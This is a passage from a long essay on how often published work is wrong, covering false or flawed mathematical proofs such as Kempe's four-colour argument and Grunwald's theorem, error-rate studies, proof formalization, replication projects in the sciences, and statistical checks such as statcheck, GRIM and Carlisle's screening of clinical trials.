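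Kempe used the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removed one such country, X, assumed that four colours were enough for the rest of the map, and then put X back. If the neighbours of X use only three colours, X can take the fourth, but if they use all four, no colour is left for X.

Kempe's solution was to swap colours. A red country forms a chain with all the countries that can be reached from it by travelling only through red and green ones. Every other country that borders the chain is blue or yellow, so swapping red and green throughout the chain never puts the same colour on both sides of a border.

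Kempe's proof correctly handles the case where X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. If the red-green chain from the red neighbour doesn't reach the green one, swapping the colours along that chain turns the red neighbour green, and X can be red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it forms a closed ring with X that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A blue-yellow chain can't cross that ring, so Kempe could turn the blue neighbour yellow without affecting the yellow neighbour, which left blue for X.

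When a region has five neighbours, one colour appears twice among them, and Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. In the map below, the neighbours of X are A, B, C, D and E, in that order around it, and P, Q and S lie further out.

| Country | Colour | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | X, B, E, P, Q |
| B | Blue | X, A, C, P |
| C | Green | X, B, D, P, S |
| D | Yellow | X, C, E, Q, S |
| E | Blue | X, A, D, Q |
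| P | Yellow | A, B, C, Q, S |
| Q | Green | A, D, E, P, S |
| S | Red | C, D, P, Q |

A red-green chain runs from A through Q and S to C, and a red-yellow chain runs from A through P and S to D, so no single swap starting at A will free red. Kempe would instead free blue by recolouring both B and E. The red-green chain separates B from D, so he can swap blue and yellow starting at B without affecting D. The red-yellow chain separates E from C, so he can swap blue and green starting at E without affecting C. B becomes yellow and E becomes green, so X can apparently be blue.

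Each swap works alone, but the swap from B also turns P blue, the swap from E also turns Q blue, and P and Q share a border. Making the swaps one after the other doesn't help. Once P is blue, the red-yellow chain is broken, and the blue-green chain from E runs through Q and P to C. Swapping that chain turns C blue, and X still touches all four colours.

Four colours are enough for this map. X and P can be red, A and D blue, B, E and S green, and C and Q yellow. Kempe's method doesn't produce a valid four-colouring from the colouring in the table. A referee who checked each swap separately would have found nothing wrong, because the error appears only when the swap from B has changed the colours that the swap from E relies on.

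Much of Kempe's work was still useful. With five colours available, a country with five differently coloured neighbours needs only one swap, so his argument does prove that five colours are enough. Brent notes that Appel and Haken used some of Kempe's ideas in their 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check 1,834 cases. Their proof also had relatively minor errors, which they corrected in a 1989 book.

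Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof of the four colour theorem in 1880, which stood until Julius Petersen refuted it in 1891. The theorem therefore had two incorrect published proofs for most of the 1880s.

### Grunwald's theorem and the number 16

Unlike Kempe's theorem, the one Wilhelm Grunwald published in 1933 was false. It concerns the *p*-adic numbers. There is one such number system for each prime *p*, and two numbers in it are close if a high power of *p* divides their difference. Number theorists often study a problem in these systems first because it is easier there. In one form, Grunwald's theorem is that a rational number is an *n*th power in the rational numbers if it is an *n*th power in the *p*-adic numbers for all but finitely many primes *p*.

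George Whaples published another proof in 1942. In 1948 Shianghao Wang found a counterexample, the number 16 with *n* = 8.

In the real numbers, 16 is the eighth power of √2. It is not the eighth power of any rational number, because √2 and −√2 are its only real eighth roots and both are irrational. The *p*-adic numbers for odd primes require a little algebra:

x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)((x − 1)² + 1)((x + 1)² + 1).

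The right side is zero if x is a square root of 2 or of −2, or if x is 1 plus a square root of −1. So 16 is an eighth power in any number system where 2, −2 or −1 has a square root.

For every odd prime *p*, at least one of −1, 2 and −2 has a *p*-adic square root. It is enough to look at remainders on division by *p*, because for these numbers a square root among the remainders always extends to a *p*-adic one. The product of two non-squares among the remainders is always a square, so if neither 2 nor −1 is a square, their product, −2, must be.

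The number 3 illustrates all three cases, since 3⁸ − 16 = 6,545 = 5 × 7 × 11 × 17. When divided by 7, 3² leaves remainder 2, so 3 acts as a square root of 2. When divided by 11, 3² leaves the same remainder as −2, so 3 acts as a square root of −2. When divided by 5, 2² leaves the same remainder as −1, so 2 acts as a square root of −1, and 3 is 1 plus that root.

The 2-adic numbers are the only exception. Any eighth power there contains the factor 2 a multiple of eight times, but 16 contains it four times. The theorem is still false, because it was supposed to hold even with finitely many such exceptions.

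For rational numbers, the statement is true for every power up to the seventh and fails only when the exponent *n* is a multiple of 8, so a mathematician who had tested it on them would probably have believed it. The calculation with 16 takes only a few lines, but the false version stood for 15 years, and a second proof of it appeared in that time. Wang published a corrected theorem in 1950 that specifies the exceptions.

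### Errors in harder mathematics

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who keeps a list of faulty proofs, quotes Vladimir Voevodsky's 2014 remark that a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments known to be correct. Voevodsky had himself published a false theorem about the algebra of shapes, with Mikhail Kapranov, in 1991. Carlos Simpson showed in 1998 that the theorem was false, but he did not identify the faulty step, and Voevodsky went on believing the proof until 2013.

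An error in the study of four-dimensional spaces lasted longer. In two theorems published in 1986, Frank Quinn stated, roughly, that a weak kind of equivalence between transformations of such a space implies a stronger kind. Gabai, Gay and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-isotopies of simply connected 4-manifolds*, showed that Quinn's justification for a key step was incorrect. They completed the proofs of both theorems without that step, but they don't know whether the step itself is true.

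Other mathematicians had relied on Quinn's theorems in the meantime. Kreck's 2001 paper *h-cobordisms between 1-connected 4-manifolds* used one of the two to classify transformations of certain spaces. Its conclusion was safe because Bernard Perron had independently proved the theorem for those spaces in 1986. Quinn's other theorem had no such independent proof. He had used it to derive a result about smooth structures on four-dimensional spaces, which specialists believed for 37 years despite the gap in the argument. The only proof of that result known to Gabai and colleagues depends on their correction.

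In 1940 Ugo Morin claimed that every smooth cubic fourfold, a four-dimensional shape given by an equation of degree three, is rational. Roughly, this means that ordinary coordinates can describe almost all of it. In *False theorems in print?*, Mumford (1994) forwarded to the QED mailing list a letter in which the number theorist Barry Mazur discussed the paper. Mazur and Joe Harris had realized immediately that Morin must be wrong, and one of Harris's students found the mistake.

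The table lists these errors with four others.

| Claim | Years standing | How the error came to light | Did the theorem survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehn's lemma, about when a loop in three-dimensional space is the edge of a disc | 19 (1910 to 1929) | Hellmuth Kneser found a gap | Yes, Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved it in the 1950s |
| Gödel's claim that his decision method for a class of logical formulas still works if they may contain an equals sign | About 30 (1933 to the mid-1960s) | Stål Aanderaa showed that the proof does not extend to these formulas | No, Warren Goldfarb showed in the early 1980s that no such method exists |
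| Morin on cubic fourfolds | At most 54 (1940 to 1994 or earlier) | Two experts disbelieved the result, and a student found the mistake | Morin's proof fails |
| A lemma on "divided powers" by Norbert Roby | Nearly 60 (1960s to 2024) | Mathematicians were formalizing the theory for a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes, by a different proof |
| Quinn on four-dimensional spaces | 37 (1986 to 2023) | Specialists re-examined the proof | Yes, by a different argument |
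| Kapranov and Voevodsky on the algebra of shapes | 7 (1991 to 1998) | Simpson showed that the result was false | No |
| The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, about telling entangled states from unentangled ones | 12 (2010 to 2022) | A group that included both original authors reported a gap, in a paper that a journal published in 2023 | Yes, other researchers proved it in 2024 |

Four of the seven theorems survived, but these are well-known cases and not a random sample. A correct proof can take a long time to find, as with Dehn's lemma, which went without one for more than 25 years after Kneser found the gap. The gap in the quantum lemma's proof put in doubt several published results that relied on the lemma, including a theorem about whether one form of entanglement can be converted into another and back without loss.

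### The dispute over false theorems

Other writers share the view of the QED list contributor who had never met a false theorem with disastrous results. Cook writes in *Proofs of false statements* that mathematicians usually uncover blunders in mainstream areas very quickly, and that proofs of plainly wrong statements are hard to think of. The essayist Gwern thinks mathematicians reject a long-accepted idea less often than they find an error in a proof.

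Cook himself mentions an exception, Gödel's claim about formulas with an equals sign, which mathematicians accepted for more than 30 years. There are others in mainstream areas. In 1908 Josip Plemelj claimed to have solved David Hilbert's twenty-first problem, and his answer stood for 81 years until Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample. Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in algebra in 1961 that stood until Amnon Neeman refuted it in 2002. In 2006 Roos showed that it holds under an extra assumption. The *Annals of Mathematics*, among the most selective journals in the field, published a paper by Zhang in 1994 that answered no to a question about four-dimensional geometry, and another in 1999 in which he answered yes.

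Most of these false theorems did not discredit a whole theory, but errors in the Italian school of algebraic geometry came closer to doing so. According to Mumford, Guido Castelnuovo was totally rigorous, and his successor Federigo Enriques admitted when a proof did not cover every case. Francesco Severi, the last of the three, began with brilliant and correct discoveries but published books full of errors in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1946, for example, he gave a formula for the greatest number of nodes, a simple kind of singular point, on a surface of a given degree. The formula gives 52 for degree 6, but a surface of that degree can have 65.

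The false theorems also made the school's correct ones much less useful. Mumford writes that other mathematicians no longer knew which of the school's results they could trust, and that Oscar Zariski and André Weil had to sort them out in the 1940s and 1950s.

A wrong proof can also matter outside mathematics. Engineers choose an encryption scheme because they believe its security theorem, so a false theorem can leave people's messages exposed. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a proof that a scheme called OCB2 was secure, and OCB2 later became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the scheme.

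When Mumford asked Mazur whether he knew of false theorems that others had built on, Mazur could not think of a clear case of a theory that collapsed. He wrote that plain errors in articles "abound" but thought the literature partly corrects itself, because mistakes often occur in the most turgid passages, which people tend not to read. He also described a paper in which Gino Fano frequently cited Morin's work on cubic fourfolds but used only the correct part.

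Fano's example is less reassuring than it seems. If he avoided the faulty part by luck, another author might not have. If he had noticed the mistake, he apparently didn't warn anyone, and Mazur and Harris had to discover it again. Experts may avoid an error in their own work but leave it in the literature, where it can mislead outsiders. The formula that Brent disproved had already misled a later author who trusted the published version.

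### A theorem can fall long after its proofs

A count of theorems that survived can also change decades later. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that send points to points by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. As Tao (2026) states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original.

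Several mathematicians published faulty proofs. Beniamino Segre alone published three, and SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* also names Wolfgang Gröbner. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

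- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the determinant as −2 everywhere and lists three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Because three points go to the same point, the map has no inverse. Anyone can confirm the three values using fraction arithmetic. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructs counterexamples in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

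Until July 2026, a list of wrong proofs would have had to record the theorem's truth as unknown. Any proof that claimed the result for three or more dimensions is now known to have a false conclusion. The two-dimensional case is still open, so a proof limited to it may have a true conclusion.

### Errors that nobody lists

Any list of wrong proofs contains only those that somebody found, which can bias it in either direction. As the objector on the QED list pointed out, people forget false proofs of false statements. When a theorem is true, whoever eventually proves it has a reason to mention the failed attempts. Historians of Dehn's lemma still discuss Dehn's proof, for example, but later writers have little reason to mention a false theorem that nobody used.

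Mazur replied that the question was about false theorems that others had built on, and that a whole theory that collapsed would be particularly hard to forget. This answer works well for large theories but less well for a theorem that five later papers used. Mazur himself added that mathematicians remember hardly any past mathematics, true or false.

The lists also have a bias in the opposite direction. Someone can refute a false theorem without reading its proof, as Wang's calculation with 16 shows, and people who test the theorem on examples may find a counterexample by accident. A true theorem has no counterexamples, so someone has to read a wrong proof of it closely enough to notice the bad step. Errors in proofs of true theorems may therefore make up a larger share of the undiscovered errors in the literature than of the errors on the lists.

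Some errors get past referees but leave no trace in the journals because someone catches them before publication. Brent recounts that the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* accepted Hans Rademacher's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and scheduled it for May 1945. Carl Siegel then found a flaw, and Rademacher withdrew the paper at the last moment. The journal never had to print a correction, and the story became widely known only because *Time* magazine reported it, which it would not have done for a less famous problem.

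The usual claim that the theorems nearly always survive is therefore too strong. It may be roughly right for a field's central theorems, which many people use and test, but that is little evidence about the thousands of ordinary papers journals publish each year. The best evidence about those papers comes from people who checked a set of them without being prompted by a famous failure.

### Estimates of an error rate

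In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Lamport (2022) went through all 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which carries short reviews of published papers. Bergman was one of the few reviewers there who read the papers carefully. Lamport counted a paper as wrong if it contained an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed and could not easily correct.

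By this count, 28 of the 84 papers (33%) contained an error, and 11 of the 84 (13%) had an incorrect result. The two figures are easy to confuse. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologized for saying in talks that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

Bergman's reviews are the best available evidence on the dispute about false theorems, because he did not choose the papers for their notoriety. Among the papers with errors, 39% had an incorrect result, so the results were usually still correct, but not nearly always. Of the eight papers with incorrect results in the first 51 reviews, two were wrong because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong.

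The sample is small and not random. All the papers were in Bergman's own field, ring theory, although Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much. Even for a random sample of this size, the plausible range for the 33% would be about 23% to 43%. Bergman may have missed some errors, which would make the true rate higher. Lamport also had to judge what counted as an error. He counted the errors in the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some confidence from having found 17 both times. But in the second count he couldn't decide about one review and classified it to match his earlier total.

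The 33% is also not a false acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many wrong papers the journals rejected. It could be the result of referees missing most errors, or of authors submitting so many wrong papers that some get past even good referees.

Published corrections give a much lower count of errors. Lamport found only one earlier paper with relevant data, by Joseph Grcar, who measured the share of papers for which journals had published a correction. Grcar wrote that few errors are reported this way. Authors may not know about a mistake, or may fix it in their next paper. Some take a long time to act, and Bernstein's list includes a 2002 paper retracted in 2017.

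Journals can also be reluctant to print corrections. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Cain (2007) accused some good journals of failing to act on reports of serious errors, and even of obstructing significant corrections. Stoimenow (2022) makes a similar complaint about mathematics journals, based on specific cases. Neither shows how common the problem is, but even if refusals are only occasional, a count of published corrections will miss some reported errors.

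AI systems can now check far more papers than Bergman could. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used one to look for errors in tens of thousands of mathematics papers on arXiv, including some by Leonhard Euler. The share in which it reported errors ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview, with dynamical systems at 11.4%. Papers on arXiv include preprints that no referee has seen, so these figures would not measure refereeing even if they were accurate.

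There are good reasons to doubt Rivin's error rates. He reports no systematic check by human experts, and his figures conflict. He gives the total number of papers as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the paper counts in his table of error rates add up to 48,996. He gives the error rate in category theory as both 6.1% and zero.

The system also made mistakes. Rivin lists seven papers by Euler as containing errors, and judges that both Euler and the model were wrong on four of them. One refutation assumes that the gaps between the exponents of a series keep growing, but the exponents are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, so the gaps are never more than 2. The error rates could be too high because of false alarms like this one, or too low because of errors the system missed.

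*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a similar count for 2,500 published papers about AI, which averaged 4.66 mistakes each. Just over half of the mistakes were in formulas and other mathematics. People confirmed 263 of them, which makes this count more credible than Rivin's. But the count includes errors in the text, tables and cross-references, so it can't be compared with Lamport's count of serious errors.

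### What formalization finds

Formalization means writing a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. It should find any gap in a faithfully translated proof. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, feared that many proofs widely considered correct are wrong, according to Slashdot's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*. Buzzard now leads the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The error in Roby's lemma was discovered when two mathematicians tried to formalize the theory of divided powers in Lean. That theory underlies one of the tools the project needs.

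Nobody had found the error by reading the proof, although specialists had relied on the theory for decades. They were right to rely on it because another proof of the same result was available. The episode supports both sides of the dispute over false theorems, since the published proof was wrong for nearly 60 years but the mathematics built on it was sound.

Dividing the number of such discoveries by the number of formalized theorems would not give a reliable error rate for published proofs. People mostly formalize important theorems that many others have already checked, so the rate for ordinary papers is probably higher. They also tend to look for the proof that is easiest to formalize, which may not be the one the journal published. And they often just fill small gaps, so the number of errors they report depends on what they think is worth mentioning.

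A computer checks only the statement typed into it. If a definition in Lean differs slightly from the one in the paper, the computer can accept a proof of a theorem that nobody meant to claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that after Lean had checked OpenAI's 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow, the outside experts reviewing it still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the mathematical claim.

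A better estimate would require checking every proof in a defined set of ordinary papers. In *Reasons to be concerned*, Bernstein argues that it is feasible to determine the error rate convincingly, and says he has started such a project for one pool of papers. He suggests that anyone told that proof errors are rare should ask whether "rare" means 20% or 40%, and how often anybody has checked the proofs carefully.

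## Reviewed findings that failed when repeated or recomputed

Experimental scientists have already repeated sets of published studies, much as Bernstein proposes rechecking proofs. In the social sciences, between about a third and three fifths of the findings recurred, depending on the project. Findings in laboratory biology recurred less often. Reviewers can't report an error that leaves no trace in the manuscript, although Smith counts failed replications against peer review. Researchers learn more about what reviewers could have caught by recalculating the printed numbers or rerunning the authors' code.

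### The main replication projects

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). It used the original materials when available, and samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effects. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications produced one, and their effects were on average half as large as the originals.

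Experimental economics did better. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals and published their analysis plans beforehand. Eleven of the 18 (61%) gave a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was 66% of its original size. Camerer told Retraction Watch, in *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016), that four of the other seven had clearly failed. He called the remaining three near misses, with large effects that fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

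In 2018 Camerer and another team published the results of repeating 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the two most prestigious general science journals. Thirteen of the findings (62%) replicated, and the effects across all 21 averaged about half their original size.

Laboratory biology has been harder to repeat. Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail for another laboratory to run it, and some of the original authors did not help. In the completed experiments, the median effect was 85% smaller than the original.

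The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative chose 60 experiments that laboratories in Brazil had published between 1998 and 2017. The experiments used three common methods, which were a test of how many cells survive, a measurement of gene activity and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The organizers assigned each experiment to three laboratories, which did not know the original result. After excluding invalid repeats, the organizers could analyse 45 experiments, and nine of these (20%) showed a significant effect in the original direction. A typical experiment originally showed a difference of 80% between two groups, and the repeats showed 8%.

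The largest project to recheck published findings in the social sciences is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which involved 865 researchers and was funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) selected papers at random from 54 journals and repeated the studies where they could find a willing team and a feasible method. Of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, 49% replicated. The rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but with only 13 education papers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

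| Project | What the teams repeated | Share that recurred | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% | Half the original |
| Experimental economics, 2016 | 18 experiments | 61% | 66% of the original |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% | About half the original |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments | 40% of positive effects, on a combination of measures | Median 85% smaller |
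| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 45 experiments | 20% | 8% difference between groups, originally 80% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | Median correlation 0.10, originally 0.25 |

None of these projects repeated studies that the same journals had rejected, so nobody knows how well reviewers and editors selected findings that would replicate. Even where half of the published findings failed, the selection was useful if only a quarter of the rejected ones would have replicated. It was no better than chance in this respect if the rejected findings would also have replicated half the time.

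### Why a failed replication does not prove the original wrong

Whether a study has replicated depends partly on the measure. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to the SCORE results and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original effect to lie within the new study's margin of error, a test that a real effect can easily fail if the original study exaggerated it. The highest comes from pooling the two studies, which favours the original because its own result is part of the evidence.

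López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested these measures on simulated studies like those in SCORE. One original study and one replication often provided too little information to draw a firm conclusion. López-Nicolás also combined each real pair of studies using methods that correct for likely bias in the original. Depending on the method, 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs still showed a significant effect, but the combined estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's.

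Many replications can fail simply because the original studies overstated the size of real effects. Each of the 18 economics replications had at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. If all 18 effects had been real and correctly measured, about 16 should have recurred, and the chance of 11 or fewer recurring would have been about one in 850. But if all 18 were real and only 66% as large as reported, about ten would be expected to recur, because an experiment with a 90% chance of detecting the full effect has only about a 57% chance of detecting the smaller one. The economics result is therefore compatible with all 18 effects being real but overstated.

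That explanation fits the experiments from *Nature* and *Science* less well. Their replications used samples about five times as large as the originals, so they could detect much weaker effects. On average, the 13 successful replications showed about three quarters of the original effect, but the eight that failed showed almost none.

No team can repeat a study exactly. Tyner and colleagues cite an American study from 2009 that used President Obama to test political behaviour. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why the original effect occurred, and a team that chooses wrongly may find no effect even if the original claim was true.

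Replicators also make mistakes. The Brazilian project excluded 53 of its 143 completed repeats, most often because a laboratory had departed from the protocol. The coordinators asked the laboratories to check the compiled data and posted the project's results online, but then found errors the checks had missed and had to revise the data for 26 repeats. The measurements also varied more than expected, which gave many repeats a smaller chance of detecting the effect than planned.

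A successful replication doesn't prove the original right, because two studies can share a flaw. If a survey finds that people who own more books are healthier, a repeat will probably find the same, whether or not books affect health. If the paper claimed that buying books makes people healthier and its reviewers didn't object, their mistake wouldn't show up in a replication rate.

### How a flawless manuscript can report a false finding

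Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their studies have a power of 50%, so a study of a true idea has a 50% chance of giving a significant result. They will confirm 50 of the true ideas. At the usual 5% significance threshold, they will also get significant results for 45 of the 900 false ideas. Journals that publish only significant results will have 95 findings, of which 45 (about 47%) are false.

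Each of the 45 false reports in this example can describe a well-designed experiment and a correct analysis, so even a perfect reviewer would find no error. Ioannidis made this argument famous in 2005 with *Why most published research findings are false*.

In general, if a share *t* of the tested ideas is true, the power is *w* and the threshold is *a*, the false share of the significant results is

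a(1 − t) / [a(1 − t) + wt].

With a threshold of 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Share of tested ideas that are true | False findings at 20% power | At 50% power | At 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 47% | 36% |
| 25% | 43% | 23% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 9% | 6% |

If another team repeated the 95 findings with samples large enough to detect almost every real effect, about 53% would replicate. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6%, and 49% of its papers replicated. So a replication rate like SCORE's could arise even if reviewers had never missed an error.

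The match is weak evidence that this is what happened, since nobody knows what share of tested ideas is true, and other combinations of assumptions would fit as well. One of SCORE's results also contradicts the simple model. When an effect doesn't exist, a replication has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant effect in the opposite direction. That should happen to about 1% of all the papers in the example, but it happened to 9.7% of SCORE's. Differences between the two studies' participants, or errors in either study, might explain some of these reversals.

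A reviewer can judge some of the formula's inputs. The manuscript gives the sample size, so a reviewer can tell when a study had little power, and one who knows the field can judge whether the idea was unlikely to be true. The paper also gives the *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. In the psychology project, 63% of the findings with an original *p*-value below 0.001 recurred, compared with two of the 11 that had barely counted as significant, with *p*-values from 0.04 to slightly above 0.05.

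A reviewer can't see the analyses that researchers leave out. If researchers measure five unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, they still have a 23% chance of at least one significant result. A paper that reports only the significant outcome looks the same as a paper by someone who measured nothing else. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need a plan that the researchers registered before collecting the data.

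### Whether experts could have foreseen the failures

Several projects asked researchers to predict the results before the replications finished, often through a prediction market. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if a finding replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, by Gordon and Pfeiffer, pooled the forecasts for four projects, including those in psychology and economics. In a 2021 analysis of 103 findings from the four projects, Gordon and colleagues reported that the markets had correctly predicted about 73% of the outcomes. For the experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the market prices correctly predicted 18 of 21 outcomes.

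SCORE tested two ways for people to predict whether findings would replicate. The Center for Open Science reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that groups using structured discussion were right 76% of the time, and a prediction market was right 78% of the time. These figures use the scoring method most favorable to each, so they slightly overstate accuracy. Still, both did better than guessing, which would have been right about half the time because about half of SCORE's findings replicated. Three automated systems did not predict the results consistently.

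Forecasters are better at ranking findings than at judging how many will fail. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* reports replication rates of 67% to 78% on four further indicators, including the beliefs of traders in a prediction market. The actual rate was 61%, so the traders were too optimistic. In the Brazilian project, researchers' predictions correlated at 0.46 with the strength of the evidence from the repeats, although few of the experiments succeeded.

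Forecasts this accurate could help a journal a lot. Suppose its reviewers are ready to accept 100 papers, of which 49 would replicate, and forecasters correctly classify 77% of each kind. They would flag 39 of the 51 papers that would fail, along with 11 that would replicate. If the journal rejected all 50, about 76% of the papers it published would replicate instead of 49%. But losing some of the 11 sound papers might be worse for readers than publishing the bad ones.

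These results weaken the defence that reviewers had no way of knowing a finding might fail. Many of the failed findings must have looked doubtful to people who had only their general knowledge and the paper or a summary of it. But a forecaster can bet against a surprising claim from a small sample without being able to identify an error, and an editor who rejected every such paper would soon face complaints from authors.

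Forecasters also had, in some ways, a much easier job than reviewers. The organizers asked them directly whether the finding would recur and combined many people's answers, while a journal asks two or three people for a broader judgement. Later forecasters also knew from earlier projects that about half of such findings fail. A reviewer in 2008 probably didn't know that so many failed. A reviewer who privately gave a finding a 40% chance of recurring might still have recommended publishing it, because the study met the standards of its time and would interest readers.

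### Errors in the printed numbers

Reviewers can see when numbers in a paper contradict each other, so these errors are better evidence against them. A program called statcheck can find some of these errors in psychology papers, which usually report a *p*-value alongside the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size). The last two determine the correct *p*-value. The program extracts all three, recalculates the *p*-value and reports any mismatch.

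If a paper reports *t* = 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and *p* = 0.03, for example, statcheck calculates *p* = 0.068, which isn't significant. The reported value may be a mistake, or it may come from a one-sided test, which halves *p* to 0.034. Readers can't tell which unless the paper reports the type of test, so some of the mismatches that statcheck finds are unreported one-sided tests rather than mistakes.

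For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016), Nuijten and colleagues used statcheck to extract and recompute more than 250,000 *p*-values from papers published in eight journals between 1985 and 2013. About half of the papers with results it could read contained at least one *p*-value that didn't match the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom. In about one paper in eight, a mismatch changed whether a result was statistically significant.

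The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average of whole-number answers is possible for the sample size. With 25 people, the average has to be a multiple of 0.04, so 3.47 is impossible.

The test becomes useless as samples grow. With 25 people, only a quarter of all two-decimal averages are possible, so a random typing error has about a 75% chance of producing an impossible one. With 80 people the chance falls to about 20%, and with 100 it is zero. It is also zero if each of 25 people answers four questions and the paper averages all the answers, because that average is taken over 100 numbers.

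Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised the test, could apply it to 71 psychology articles. In *The GRIM Test* (2017), they reported that 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets. The data confirmed at least one reporting error in each of the nine articles, three of which needed extensive corrections. The other authors may have had better or worse reasons for not replying, so the rate of three in nine can't be applied to their articles.

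These results agree with the experiment by Cole and colleagues, in which most readers asked to look for discrepancies in a published trial found none. Reviewers rarely recalculate anything, so peer review misses errors that a program can find in seconds. Most of these mismatches don't change the paper's conclusion, so they matter less than you'd expect from their number. But a wrong average can be the only visible sign that somebody mishandled the data or made it up.

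Reviewers could also catch false statements about other papers. Baethge and Jergas, in *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked 32,074 references in medical papers against the sources they cited. They found that 16.9% misrepresented the source, including 8.0% that made a claim the source did not support at all. The error rate had not improved over the previous decade. At the 8.0% rate, a paper with 40 references would contain about three of these serious errors. To find them, a reviewer would have to check 40 other papers, which could take longer than the rest of the review.

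John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, checks randomized trials by comparing the patient groups before treatment. Chance alone should decide how closely the groups match on measurements such as age and weight. If they match too well or too badly across many measurements, somebody may have made an error or invented the data. According to Akst's *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed*, Carlisle screened 5,087 published trials this way, and about 80 (1.6%) raised concern. More than half of those were very likely to contain errors in key data.

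Few reviewers would know how to run such a test. In a survey of 71 people with experience assessing suspicious studies, many were unfamiliar with the statistical checks proposed for a tool to spot untrustworthy trials. Appraising a trial's methods can't replace these checks, because an invented trial can describe excellent methods.

### What reviewers could find with the data and code

As an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle also assessed 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He judged that 67 (44%) of the 153 trials that came with a spreadsheet of individual patients' data contained false data, compared with six (2%) of the 373 that came without one.

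Carlisle found problems in the spreadsheets that were not visible in the manuscripts. Someone had copied blocks of numbers from one set of patients to another, and there were impossible values and incorrect calculations. An average calculated from copied data can look ordinary in a table. He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data were extensive enough to make the whole trial untrustworthy, and put 40 of the 153 trials with patient data in this category, compared with three of the 373 without.

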